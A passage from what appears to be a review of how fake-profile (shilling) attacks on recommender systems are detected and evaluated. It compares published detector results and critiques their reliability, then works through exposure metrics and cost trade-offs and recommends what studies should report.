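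| Detector | Recall, AIA | False alarm rate, AIA | Recall, AUSH | False alarm rate, AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 100% | 7.4% | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| CoDetector | 87.1% | 1.2% | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| DegreeSAD | 19.3% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 0.6% |
| FAP | 34.9% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GAD | 100% | 1.7% | 98.5% | 2.6% |
| STOP | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

Across all the attacks, datasets and targets, STOP's false alarm rate never exceeded 1%. Its recall was at least 97.5% except in an AIA attack on unpopular FilmTrust items, where there were about six fakes and it caught only 71.3% of them. Feng and colleagues report that, on average, STOP's recall was 12.34% higher than that of the competing detectors and its false alarm rate was 2.75% lower.

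Reporting the average advantage to two decimal places overstates its certainty. For Leg-UP attacks on random targets, each of the five rival detectors has the same recall, to three decimal places, on MovieLens and FilmTrust at all three attack sizes. Fifteen matching results are very unlikely from such different datasets, so at least one set of results was probably copied by mistake. STOP's own results for Leg-UP differ between the two datasets.

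Feng and colleagues then looked for the smallest attack that STOP could detect on the Douban data. With three fake profiles, it caught all of them in AUSH and Leg-UP attacks but none in random, bandwagon, AIA or CLeaR attacks. With six, it missed only the AIA attack. The random attack is one of the oldest and simplest, so STOP missed its three profiles because there were so few of them, not because they were well disguised.

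The paper argues that attacks this small cannot do substantial damage. Its evidence is the recommender's hit rate, which fell by at most about 1.1 percentage points in the attacks that escaped detection. But for most of the attacks, that rate was already about 79% before any fakes were added, so it appears to measure general recommendation quality, which can stay almost the same while an attack succeeds.

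### Searching unlabelled data

In their survey *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) complain that defences rarely deal with real unlabelled data. Mostly the same team ran STOP on four such datasets, each with a million ratings and no injected fakes.

| Data | Users | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 165,531 | 11 |
| Amazon films and television | 177,374 | 11 |
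| Dianping restaurants | 218,165 | 10 |
| JD products | 512,268 | 11 |

To check whether the flags were plausible, the researchers had ChatGPT-5 Thinking rate the sentiment of the flagged users' reviews and compared it with their star ratings. They describe one user from each dataset in detail. The JD user repeated "Sure" six times in one review and padded others with punctuation. The film reviewer gave middling or good ratings to films described as "Subpar" or "Too boring".

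Other cases are weaker. The Amazon book reader gave 14 of 22 books full marks with bland praise, and rated one low with the comment "Wish for a better ending". The Dianping user wrote detailed reviews of restaurants rated four stars, but only "Very convenient" about the one rated five. Many honest customers write like this. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that promotions or gift cards could explain some of the patterns, and that a final judgement would need platform logs and other evidence.

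They also found items that several flagged users had rated suspiciously. Shared targets are usually better evidence of an attack than one person's writing style. But STOP links users who have rated many of the same items, so the users it flags may share items even if no attacker connects them.

An investigation like this could estimate precision if the judges had independent evidence and did not know which users the detector had flagged. The judges could examine the 43 flagged users mixed with, say, 43 others who had rated about as many items. If they confirmed every flagged user as fake, precision would probably be at least 93%.

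Recall would still be unknown, because nobody has counted the fakes among the million or so unflagged users. Checking a random sample would be slow, because if one user in 1,000 were fake, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one on average. The researcher could inject known fakes into the same data and measure how many the detector finds, but this would measure recall only for fakes of that kind.

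The small number of flags does not show that fakes are rare. A user with fewer than ten ratings cannot share ten items with anyone, and the average user has about six ratings in the Amazon book data and two in the JD data. STOP may therefore have been unable to assess most users in either dataset properly. Going by the profile lengths Feng and colleagues list, the shortest fakes in the labelled experiments had about 12 ratings, so those experiments did not test STOP on fakes with fewer than ten.

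JD and Jingdong are the same company, but Xu and colleagues list 10.71% of their Jingdong users as malicious, while STOP flagged 0.002% of its JD users. At the higher share, the larger dataset would contain about 55,000 malicious users. The two studies looked for different behaviour, and Xu and colleagues may have collected more accused users than a random sample would contain. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, or outside them.

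### Training and testing on the same generator

A program that generates fake profiles can leave accidental marks on them. In the running example, every fake profile rates the target and 49 filler films, so each has exactly 50 ratings. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 genuine users also have exactly 50 ratings. A detector that learns to flag this number has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, but it has learned nothing about manipulation. If the next attacker gives the fakes between 40 and 60 ratings each, spread evenly over that range, the detector catches about five of the 100 fakes and its precision falls to about 9%.

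Keeping some of the fakes out of the training data does not expose the problem if they come from the same generator, because they carry the same mark. STOP may have benefited from a similar mark. In most of the staged attacks, every fake had the same number of ratings (20, 30, 40 or 50 on MovieLens), and STOP uses that number as one of its features. A test that varied the number would show how much this matters.

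A detector's settings can also fit one attack too closely. Feng and colleagues varied two of STOP's thresholds on a MovieLens attack with about six fake users. Recall was 100% when the first threshold was between 0.3 and 0.35, but zero when it was above 0.55. For the second threshold, which they set to 0.5, recall was about 83% up to 0.45 and zero above 0.5. They could measure these drops in recall because they knew which users were fake. An operator facing a different attack would not know whether the same settings still worked.

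Tests on unseen attacks help show whether a detector has learned more than the patterns of one attack generator. SemanticShield passed such a test on two attacks held out of its training. The test is weaker if the held-out attack closely resembles one used in training. For example, AUSH and Leg-UP generate profiles with the same type of neural network, so a detector trained on one may detect the other easily. Holding out a whole family of attacks is better.

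New data can be as difficult for a detector as new attacks. AutoDAP, trained only on MovieLens, missed most of the fakes in Amazon data. To find the cause of such a failure, researchers should change the attack and the dataset separately before changing both together.

Researchers still choose the unseen attacks they use to test a detector, so these tests do not show what would happen if an attacker studied the detector and adapted to it. Williams simulated this kind of adaptation in 2006 by altering attack profiles to look more genuine.

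### When low recall is evidence of stealth

Papers that propose attacks often run a detector on their own fake profiles and present its low precision and recall as proof that the attack is hard to detect. The result depends heavily on the detector. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) used FAP, a 2015 detector, and called it the state of the art among unsupervised detectors. *AlignPoison* still used FAP in 2026 to measure recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

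Even FAP gives very different results when different researchers test it. The table compares its recall on FilmTrust data in the 2023 paper with that in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

| Attack | 2023 paper, 50 fakes | Feng and colleagues, attack size 0.35% | Feng and colleagues, attack size 1.65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 100% | 53% |
| Bandwagon | 25% | 93% | 46% |
| AUSH | 26% | 100% | 58% |

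The 2023 paper used a smaller version of FilmTrust, with 780 users instead of 1,515, and a larger attack of about 6%. FAP's starting users and the number of users it flagged may also have differed. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that AUSH is hard to detect, and someone who saw only the second might conclude the opposite.

*Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* notes that FAP's performance depends strongly on the data and that fakes are easier to find in dense datasets, where users have rated a larger share of the items. In most of the paper's tests, recall was slightly higher than precision, which means that FAP flagged slightly more users than there were fakes. The next table compares FAP's recall with the recall from flagging about 50 users at random. PC-Attack is the attack the paper proposes.

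| Data | Share of possible ratings present | Recall of random flags | Recall, random attack | Recall, PC-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 5.1% | 6% | 24.7% | 3.1% |
| Amazon automotive | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Amazon tools | 0.3% | 4% | 4.9% | 2.7% |

On the two sparse Amazon datasets, FAP did little better than chance even against the random attack, which does little to disguise its fake profiles. Its zero recall for PC-Attack on those datasets therefore shows mainly that FAP does not work on them. The FilmTrust result is more informative. FAP found a quarter of the random attack's fake profiles but hardly any of PC-Attack's, which supports the narrower claim that PC-Attack is harder than a random attack for FAP to detect there.

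A convincing stealth test therefore needs a simple attack that the detector can catch on the same data, as well as several detectors that work in different ways, including recent ones. Feng and colleagues found that DegreeSAD caught 41.9% of the AUSH fakes in the MovieLens test above, while FAP and STOP caught all of them. An attack paper that used only DegreeSAD could have reported that most of its fakes escaped detection.

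### What shared libraries standardise

Some of these discrepancies come from differences in how researchers prepare their data and set up their attacks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* introduces ShillingREC, a software library meant to make comparisons fairer by providing common procedures for loading and cleaning data, generating attacks, training recommenders and calculating results. It also stores the poisoned datasets and records each run's settings, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on the same data. Two earlier libraries serve a similar purpose, but RecAD concentrates on ratings and ARLib on data such as clicks, while ShillingREC handles both.

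Using the same procedures across datasets makes it easier to see when a difference in results comes from the data. In ShillingREC's tests on the NeuMF recommender, a random attack raised the target items' hit rate in lists of 50 recommendations from 2% to 99% on a dataset of DVD ratings, but only from 1.6% to 3.7% on MovieLens.

However, the library does not include detectors, so researchers must choose their own comparison detectors, thresholds and training data. Its published experiments also use far more fake profiles than most detection studies, equal to 20% of the users. At that attack size, the detector in the running example would have 95% precision, compared with 49% at an attack size of 1%.

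A shared library of attack code doesn't solve the problem of labels, because it still treats all the original users as genuine and only the generated ones as fake. If every research group trains its detectors on profiles from the same library, the results will be easier to compare, but the detectors could all learn to recognize the same incidental features of the generated profiles.

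## How the metrics rank the same detectors differently

Even with perfect labels, different metrics can rank the same detectors differently. Suppose the attacker again adds 100 fake profiles to the film site's 10,000 genuine ones, but now adds ten a day for ten days. The recommender retrains daily, just after that day's fakes arrive, and each fake in the training data adds 0.2 percentage points to the target film's hit rate.

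Detector A audits all profiles once, at the end of day ten, with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Detector B checks profiles before each retraining, with 60% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate over the whole period. Any fake profile it misses stays in the data. The operator removes every profile that A or B flags. Detector C monitors films instead of users. It flags the target film at the end of day two, and the operator freezes that film's recent ratings and any new ones.

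| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Genuine users flagged | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Precision | 49% | 86% | undefined |
| Recall | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| F-measure | 64% | 71% | undefined |
| Detection delay | 10 days | less than a day | 2 days |
| Accumulated exposure by day 10 | 110 point-days | 44 point-days | 6 point-days |
| Further exposure per day | 1 point | 8 points | none |

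A scores better than B on recall, but B scores better on precision, the F-measure and delay. C has the lowest exposure, although it detected nothing by the usual count of users.

B's precision also depends on when the researcher calculates it. If B flags all ten genuine users and six of that day's ten fakes at its first check, its precision on day one is only 38%.

### Accumulated exposure

Accumulated exposure is the target's extra hit rate added up over time:

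accumulated exposure = Σ over days (target's hit rate − its hit rate on clean data)

The unit is the point-day. On a site with 10,000 users, one point-day means 100 extra users have the film on their lists for one day.

With A, the hit rate is 2 points too high on day one, 4 on day two and 20 on day ten, for a total of 110 point-days. The five fakes left after the audit together add 1 point-day per day. B lets through four of every ten fakes, so its total by day ten is 40% of A's, or 44 point-days, but its 40 surviving fakes then add 8 point-days per day. After x more days the totals are 110 + x for A and 44 + 8x for B, which are equal when x is about 9.4. B therefore has the lower total if the test ends on day ten, but A has the lower total if it ends on day 30, with 130 point-days to B's 204.

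Most of A's exposure comes from its schedule. If the same program ran before every retraining with the same error rates, it would accumulate only 5.5 point-days by day ten, slightly less than C.

C's exposure stays at zero only while the freeze lasts. If three genuine users rate the film each day, by day ten the operator is holding back 30 genuine ratings as well as the 100 fake ones. If the operator then lifts the freeze without identifying the fakes, the next model is trained on all 100 fake ratings and the hit rate rises by 20 points. C's total exposure would exceed B's in just over three days.

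Removing fakes may not undo all of their effects either. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and others in which people tended to shift their ratings towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Genuine users who saw an inflated prediction may leave inflated ratings that no detector of fakes will remove. If so, A's single point a day after the audit is too low, and early detection is worth more than the table suggests.

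### When later fakes add less

Assuming that every fake adds 0.2 points ignores saturation. When average profiles pushed films on Lam and Riedl's user-based recommender, 25 fakes produced 67% of the increase in list occupancy that 100 produced, and 50 produced 87%. The next table applies this curve to the invented attack, keeping the effect of 100 fakes at 20 points. It interpolates linearly between the measured attack sizes and assumes that surviving fakes have the same effect as a new attack with that many fakes.

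| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated exposure by day 10 | 159 point-days | 105 point-days | 16 point-days |
| Further exposure per day | 2.7 points | 15.8 points | none |

A now overtakes B after about four more days instead of nine, because the 40 fakes B misses still cause 79% of the full effect. If the film needed 50 fakes to reach anybody's list, those 40 would be too few, and B would prevent all of the exposure with a recall of 60%.

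### Reversals in published results

The software library *RecAD* (2023) includes tests of several detectors against the same attacks. It reports precision and recall separately for fake and genuine users, so readers can work out the false alarm rate and the share of fakes in each test. The table shows the results for five of its detectors against an attack called AIA. The last column assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

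| Detector | Fakes per 100 genuine users | Recall | False alarm rate | Reported precision | Precision at an attack size of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | 64 | 91.0% | 5.4% | 91.5% | 14% |
| CoDetector | 64 | 84.6% | 13.9% | 79.6% | 6% |
| DegreeSAD | 64 | 63.0% | 15.5% | 72.0% | 4% |
| FAP | 5 | 18.4% | 0.8% | 52.6% | 19% |
| PCASelectUser | 5 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 2% |

FAP has much lower reported precision than BayesDetector, but higher precision when the two are compared at the same attack size. It still misses four fifths of the fakes, so it would suit an operator with few people to check flagged accounts better than one trying to remove all the fakes from the data.

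A sixth detector, SemiSAD, flagged nobody. It therefore classified every genuine user correctly, which gave it an F-measure of 0.945 for genuine users, the same as BayesDetector's.

*RecAD* also compared the target items' hit rates before and after PCASelectUser removed the users it had flagged. For two of the attacks, average and WGAN, the targets ranked higher with the detector than without it. *RecAD* interprets this as the detector helping the attackers and urges researchers to report label metrics and exposure together.

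A higher hit rate after detection could also mean that the targets were returning to normal, because both attacks had lowered it. On the MovieLens data, the targets' top-ten hit rate was 0.50% with no attack, 0.16% under the average attack and 0.23% under WGAN. Variation between training runs is another possible explanation, since PCASelectUser caught only 5.7% of the WGAN fakes. The advice to report both kinds of metric is sound, but readers also need the clean hit rate to judge whether a change after detection is harm or recovery.

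### A cost formula

An operator can combine the errors and the exposure into one cost:

cost = m × surviving fakes + g × genuine users flagged + e × accumulated exposure

Here g is the loss from one false flag and e is the loss from one point-day. The weight m covers the harm a surviving fake account may do later, such as promoting another film. It should exclude the exposure already counted in the last term, so that the same harm isn't counted twice.

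C leaves all 100 accounts in place, so it is the most sensitive to m. If e is 1 and false flags add no loss, A's total loss over 30 days is lower than C's once each surviving account adds more than about 1.3 point-days.

The formula adapts one that Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, proposed for industrial systems:

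defender's loss = cost of an alarm × false positive rate × length of the period + damage during the detection delay

For the CUSUM detector described earlier, on a site with 1,000 new profiles a day, lowering the threshold from 6.9 to 4.6 brings the alarm forward by about three profiles, or four and a half minutes. It also raises the number of false alarms over 30 days from about 6 to 81. At ten minutes per check, the extra false alarms would take the operator about 12 hours, which is worthwhile only if an attack does a lot of damage in those few minutes. Ghafouri and colleagues also consider thresholds that change over time, making the detector more sensitive when an attack would do more damage. A shop might lower its threshold during a product launch, for example.

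Other work weighs the two kinds of error separately. *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (2019) models a platform that earns commission from applications and loses reputation through both undetected cheating and false accusations. The commission grows with an application's rating, so the platform would profit from fake ratings if undetected cheating didn't hurt its reputation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which studies marketplace sellers run by language models, adds consumer harm and the share of sales that an honest seller loses through false complaints, giving them equal weight. A recommender operator could similarly measure false flags by lost sales instead of by the number of users wrongly flagged.

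Training a detector can involve the same choice of weights. Li and colleagues trained SemanticShield on equal numbers of fake and genuine users, but penalised it more for missing a fake than for flagging a genuine user. This weighting is better suited to operators who review or discount flagged profiles than to those who ban them automatically.

Exposure also depends on how attackers respond to the defence. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate the loss from an attack that starts at the most damaging time. An attacker who knows that A audits at the end of day ten could add all 100 fakes on day one, gaining 200 point-days before the audit instead of 110. The same change would raise B's exposure from 44 to 80 by day ten, and C's from 6 to 40 if its alarm still took two days. But stronger attacks may be easier to catch. In *IndirectAD*, the version with the greatest effect at an attack size of 0.1%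 was also easier to detect. A detector could therefore reduce exposure by pushing attackers towards weaker versions, a benefit that recall on a fixed attack does not measure.

The published cost-benefit analysis of recommender attacks covers the attacker's costs and benefits. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, found that attackers could profit even after paying to insert ratings. Lam and Riedl had already proposed judging attacks by cost and benefit, where costs include the number of accounts, the knowledge required and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

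Suppose each fake account costs £1 and each point-day earns the attacker £1. The attack costs £100, which the attacker recovers by day 10 against A, by day 17 against B, and never against C. A defence can therefore make an attack unprofitable without catching every fake. Raising the price of an account has a similar effect.

### Four ways to act on the flags

The best choice among A, B and C depends on what the operator does next. The following comparisons set m to 0 and e to 1.

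With automatic banning, false flags are harmful because they ban genuine users, and C can't be used because it identifies no accounts to ban. Over 30 days, the total harm in point-days is 130 + 100g with A and 204 + 10g with B, where g is the harm of banning one genuine user. A is better only if g is less than about 0.8, which would mean treating a wrongful ban as less serious than about 80 people having the promoted film on their lists for a day. Most operators would probably choose B.

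With human review, a false flag adds a few minutes of work. At ten minutes per check, B's 70 flags take about 12 hours to review, and A's take 32. A finds 35 more fakes, but each one takes about 36 minutes of extra work. If A's operator removes nobody until the review is finished, the four eight-hour days of checking also add nearly 80 point-days of exposure.

Detector C could help reviewers most, even though its precision is undefined. By the end of day two, 20 fake and six genuine users have recently rated the target film, so 77% of the accounts to check are fake. Checking everyone who rates the film during the ten days would take about 22 hours and could find all 100 fakes if the reviewers made no mistakes.

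Silent discounting makes each false flag less harmful. Suppose every flagged profile keeps a fifth of its weight and its effect falls in proportion. Running A's program daily would then allow 26 point-days by day ten, compared with 57 for B. A would also discount 100 genuine users instead of ten, but that would remove only 0.8% of genuine users' total weight. The operator still needs to check some flags, since users who don't know about the discount cannot appeal.

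In a periodic audit, exposure before the audit is the same for every detector. If A's and B's programs both run once at the end of day ten, A leaves 1 point a day and B leaves 8. Over the next 90 days, A prevents 630 more point-days of exposure than B but removes 90 more genuine users. A is the better choice unless losing one genuine user is worse than 7 point-days of exposure. That threshold is much higher than the one for automatic banning over 30 days.

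### What each metric can answer

| Metric | Question it answers | What the researcher must know | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of flags will reviewers find correct? | Labels of the flagged profiles | Fakes are more common in the test than on the site |
| Recall | What share of the fakes does the detector catch? | Every fake in the data | The few missed fakes do most of the harm |
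| False alarm rate | What share of genuine users would automatic removal affect? | Labels of the genuine users | Fakes are so rare that even a low rate makes most flags wrong |
| F-measure | Which threshold balances precision and recall? | All the labels | Missed fakes and false flags have different costs |
| ROC area | How well does the detector rank fakes above genuine users? | Scores and labels | The operator can act only on the highest scores |
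| Precision-recall area | How well does it rank profiles near the top? | Scores, labels and the share of fakes | Studies have different shares of fakes |
| Recall at a fixed false alarm rate | How many fakes can it catch within a limit on false flags? | Labels, and scores for many genuine users | A few genuine users determine the threshold |
| Detection delay | Will the alarm come before the next retraining? | When the attack began | The average leaves out missed attacks |
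| Average run length | How often will staff face a false alarm? | A long period without attacks | Real traffic has bursts that the test lacks |
| Prediction shift | How far did the displayed ratings move? | The target and the clean predictions | The site shows lists, and the target stays below the cut-off |
| Hit-rate change | How many more users see the target? | The target, the list length and the clean hit rate | The attack affects only a small group of users |
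| Accumulated exposure | How much promotion did the attacker gain in total? | The target's hit rate over time, with and without the attack | The test ends before the surviving fakes have done much harm |
| Residual impact | How much harm remains after the defence acts? | Results for clean, attacked and defended data | The attack was weak to begin with |
| Collateral loss | What does the defence cost when nobody is attacking? | Results with the defence on clean data | A small group of users bears most of the loss |
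| MAE | How accurate are predicted ratings overall? | Actual ratings in the test data | The attack changes only a few items |

### The smallest useful set of figures

Papers seldom report everything an operator needs to estimate the harm from an attack. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists attacks, and 14 of the 17 entries that name a metric use hit rate, while detector papers often report only label metrics. *AlignPoison* measures both exposure and detection, but not the target's hit rate after removing the users FAP flagged.

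Readers can sometimes use a detector's accuracy, recall and precision to calculate its false alarm rate and the share of profiles that were fake. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a detector called BaseDetect on MovieLens data. Against the paper's own attack, BaseDetect had 38.5% accuracy, 34.5% recall and 36% precision. If all three figures come from the same counts, about 48% of the profiles were fake and BaseDetect flagged about 58% of the genuine users. For an older attack, PoisonRec, the same calculation gives 35% fake profiles and about 5% of genuine users flagged. By these estimates, accuracy was lower against the newer attack because BaseDetect raised many more false alarms and missed more fakes. A stealthier attack would not by itself explain why it flagged most genuine users. The raw counts would show whether the test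 had changed or the published figures were inconsistent.

A study of a detector that flags users should report at least:

- the numbers of fake and genuine users, and how many of each the detector flagged, for every attack and at a threshold chosen without that attack's labels;
- when each fake arrived, when the detector flagged it, when the model retrained, and how many false alarms per day occurred without an attack;
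- the target's hit rate after each retraining, with the attack and the defence each switched on and off, and the length of the recommendation list;
- ordinary recommendation quality in the same four runs;
- how much the results varied when the researchers repeated the training.

Readers can calculate all the label metrics at that threshold from the counts, and the delay and the share of fakes caught before each retraining from the dates. They can calculate accumulated exposure and the share of harm removed from the hit rates, then apply their own values of m, g and e. The areas under the curves also require the detector's score for every profile, which researchers can publish in a file with the labels and arrival times. If the site displays predicted ratings, the study should also report prediction shift.
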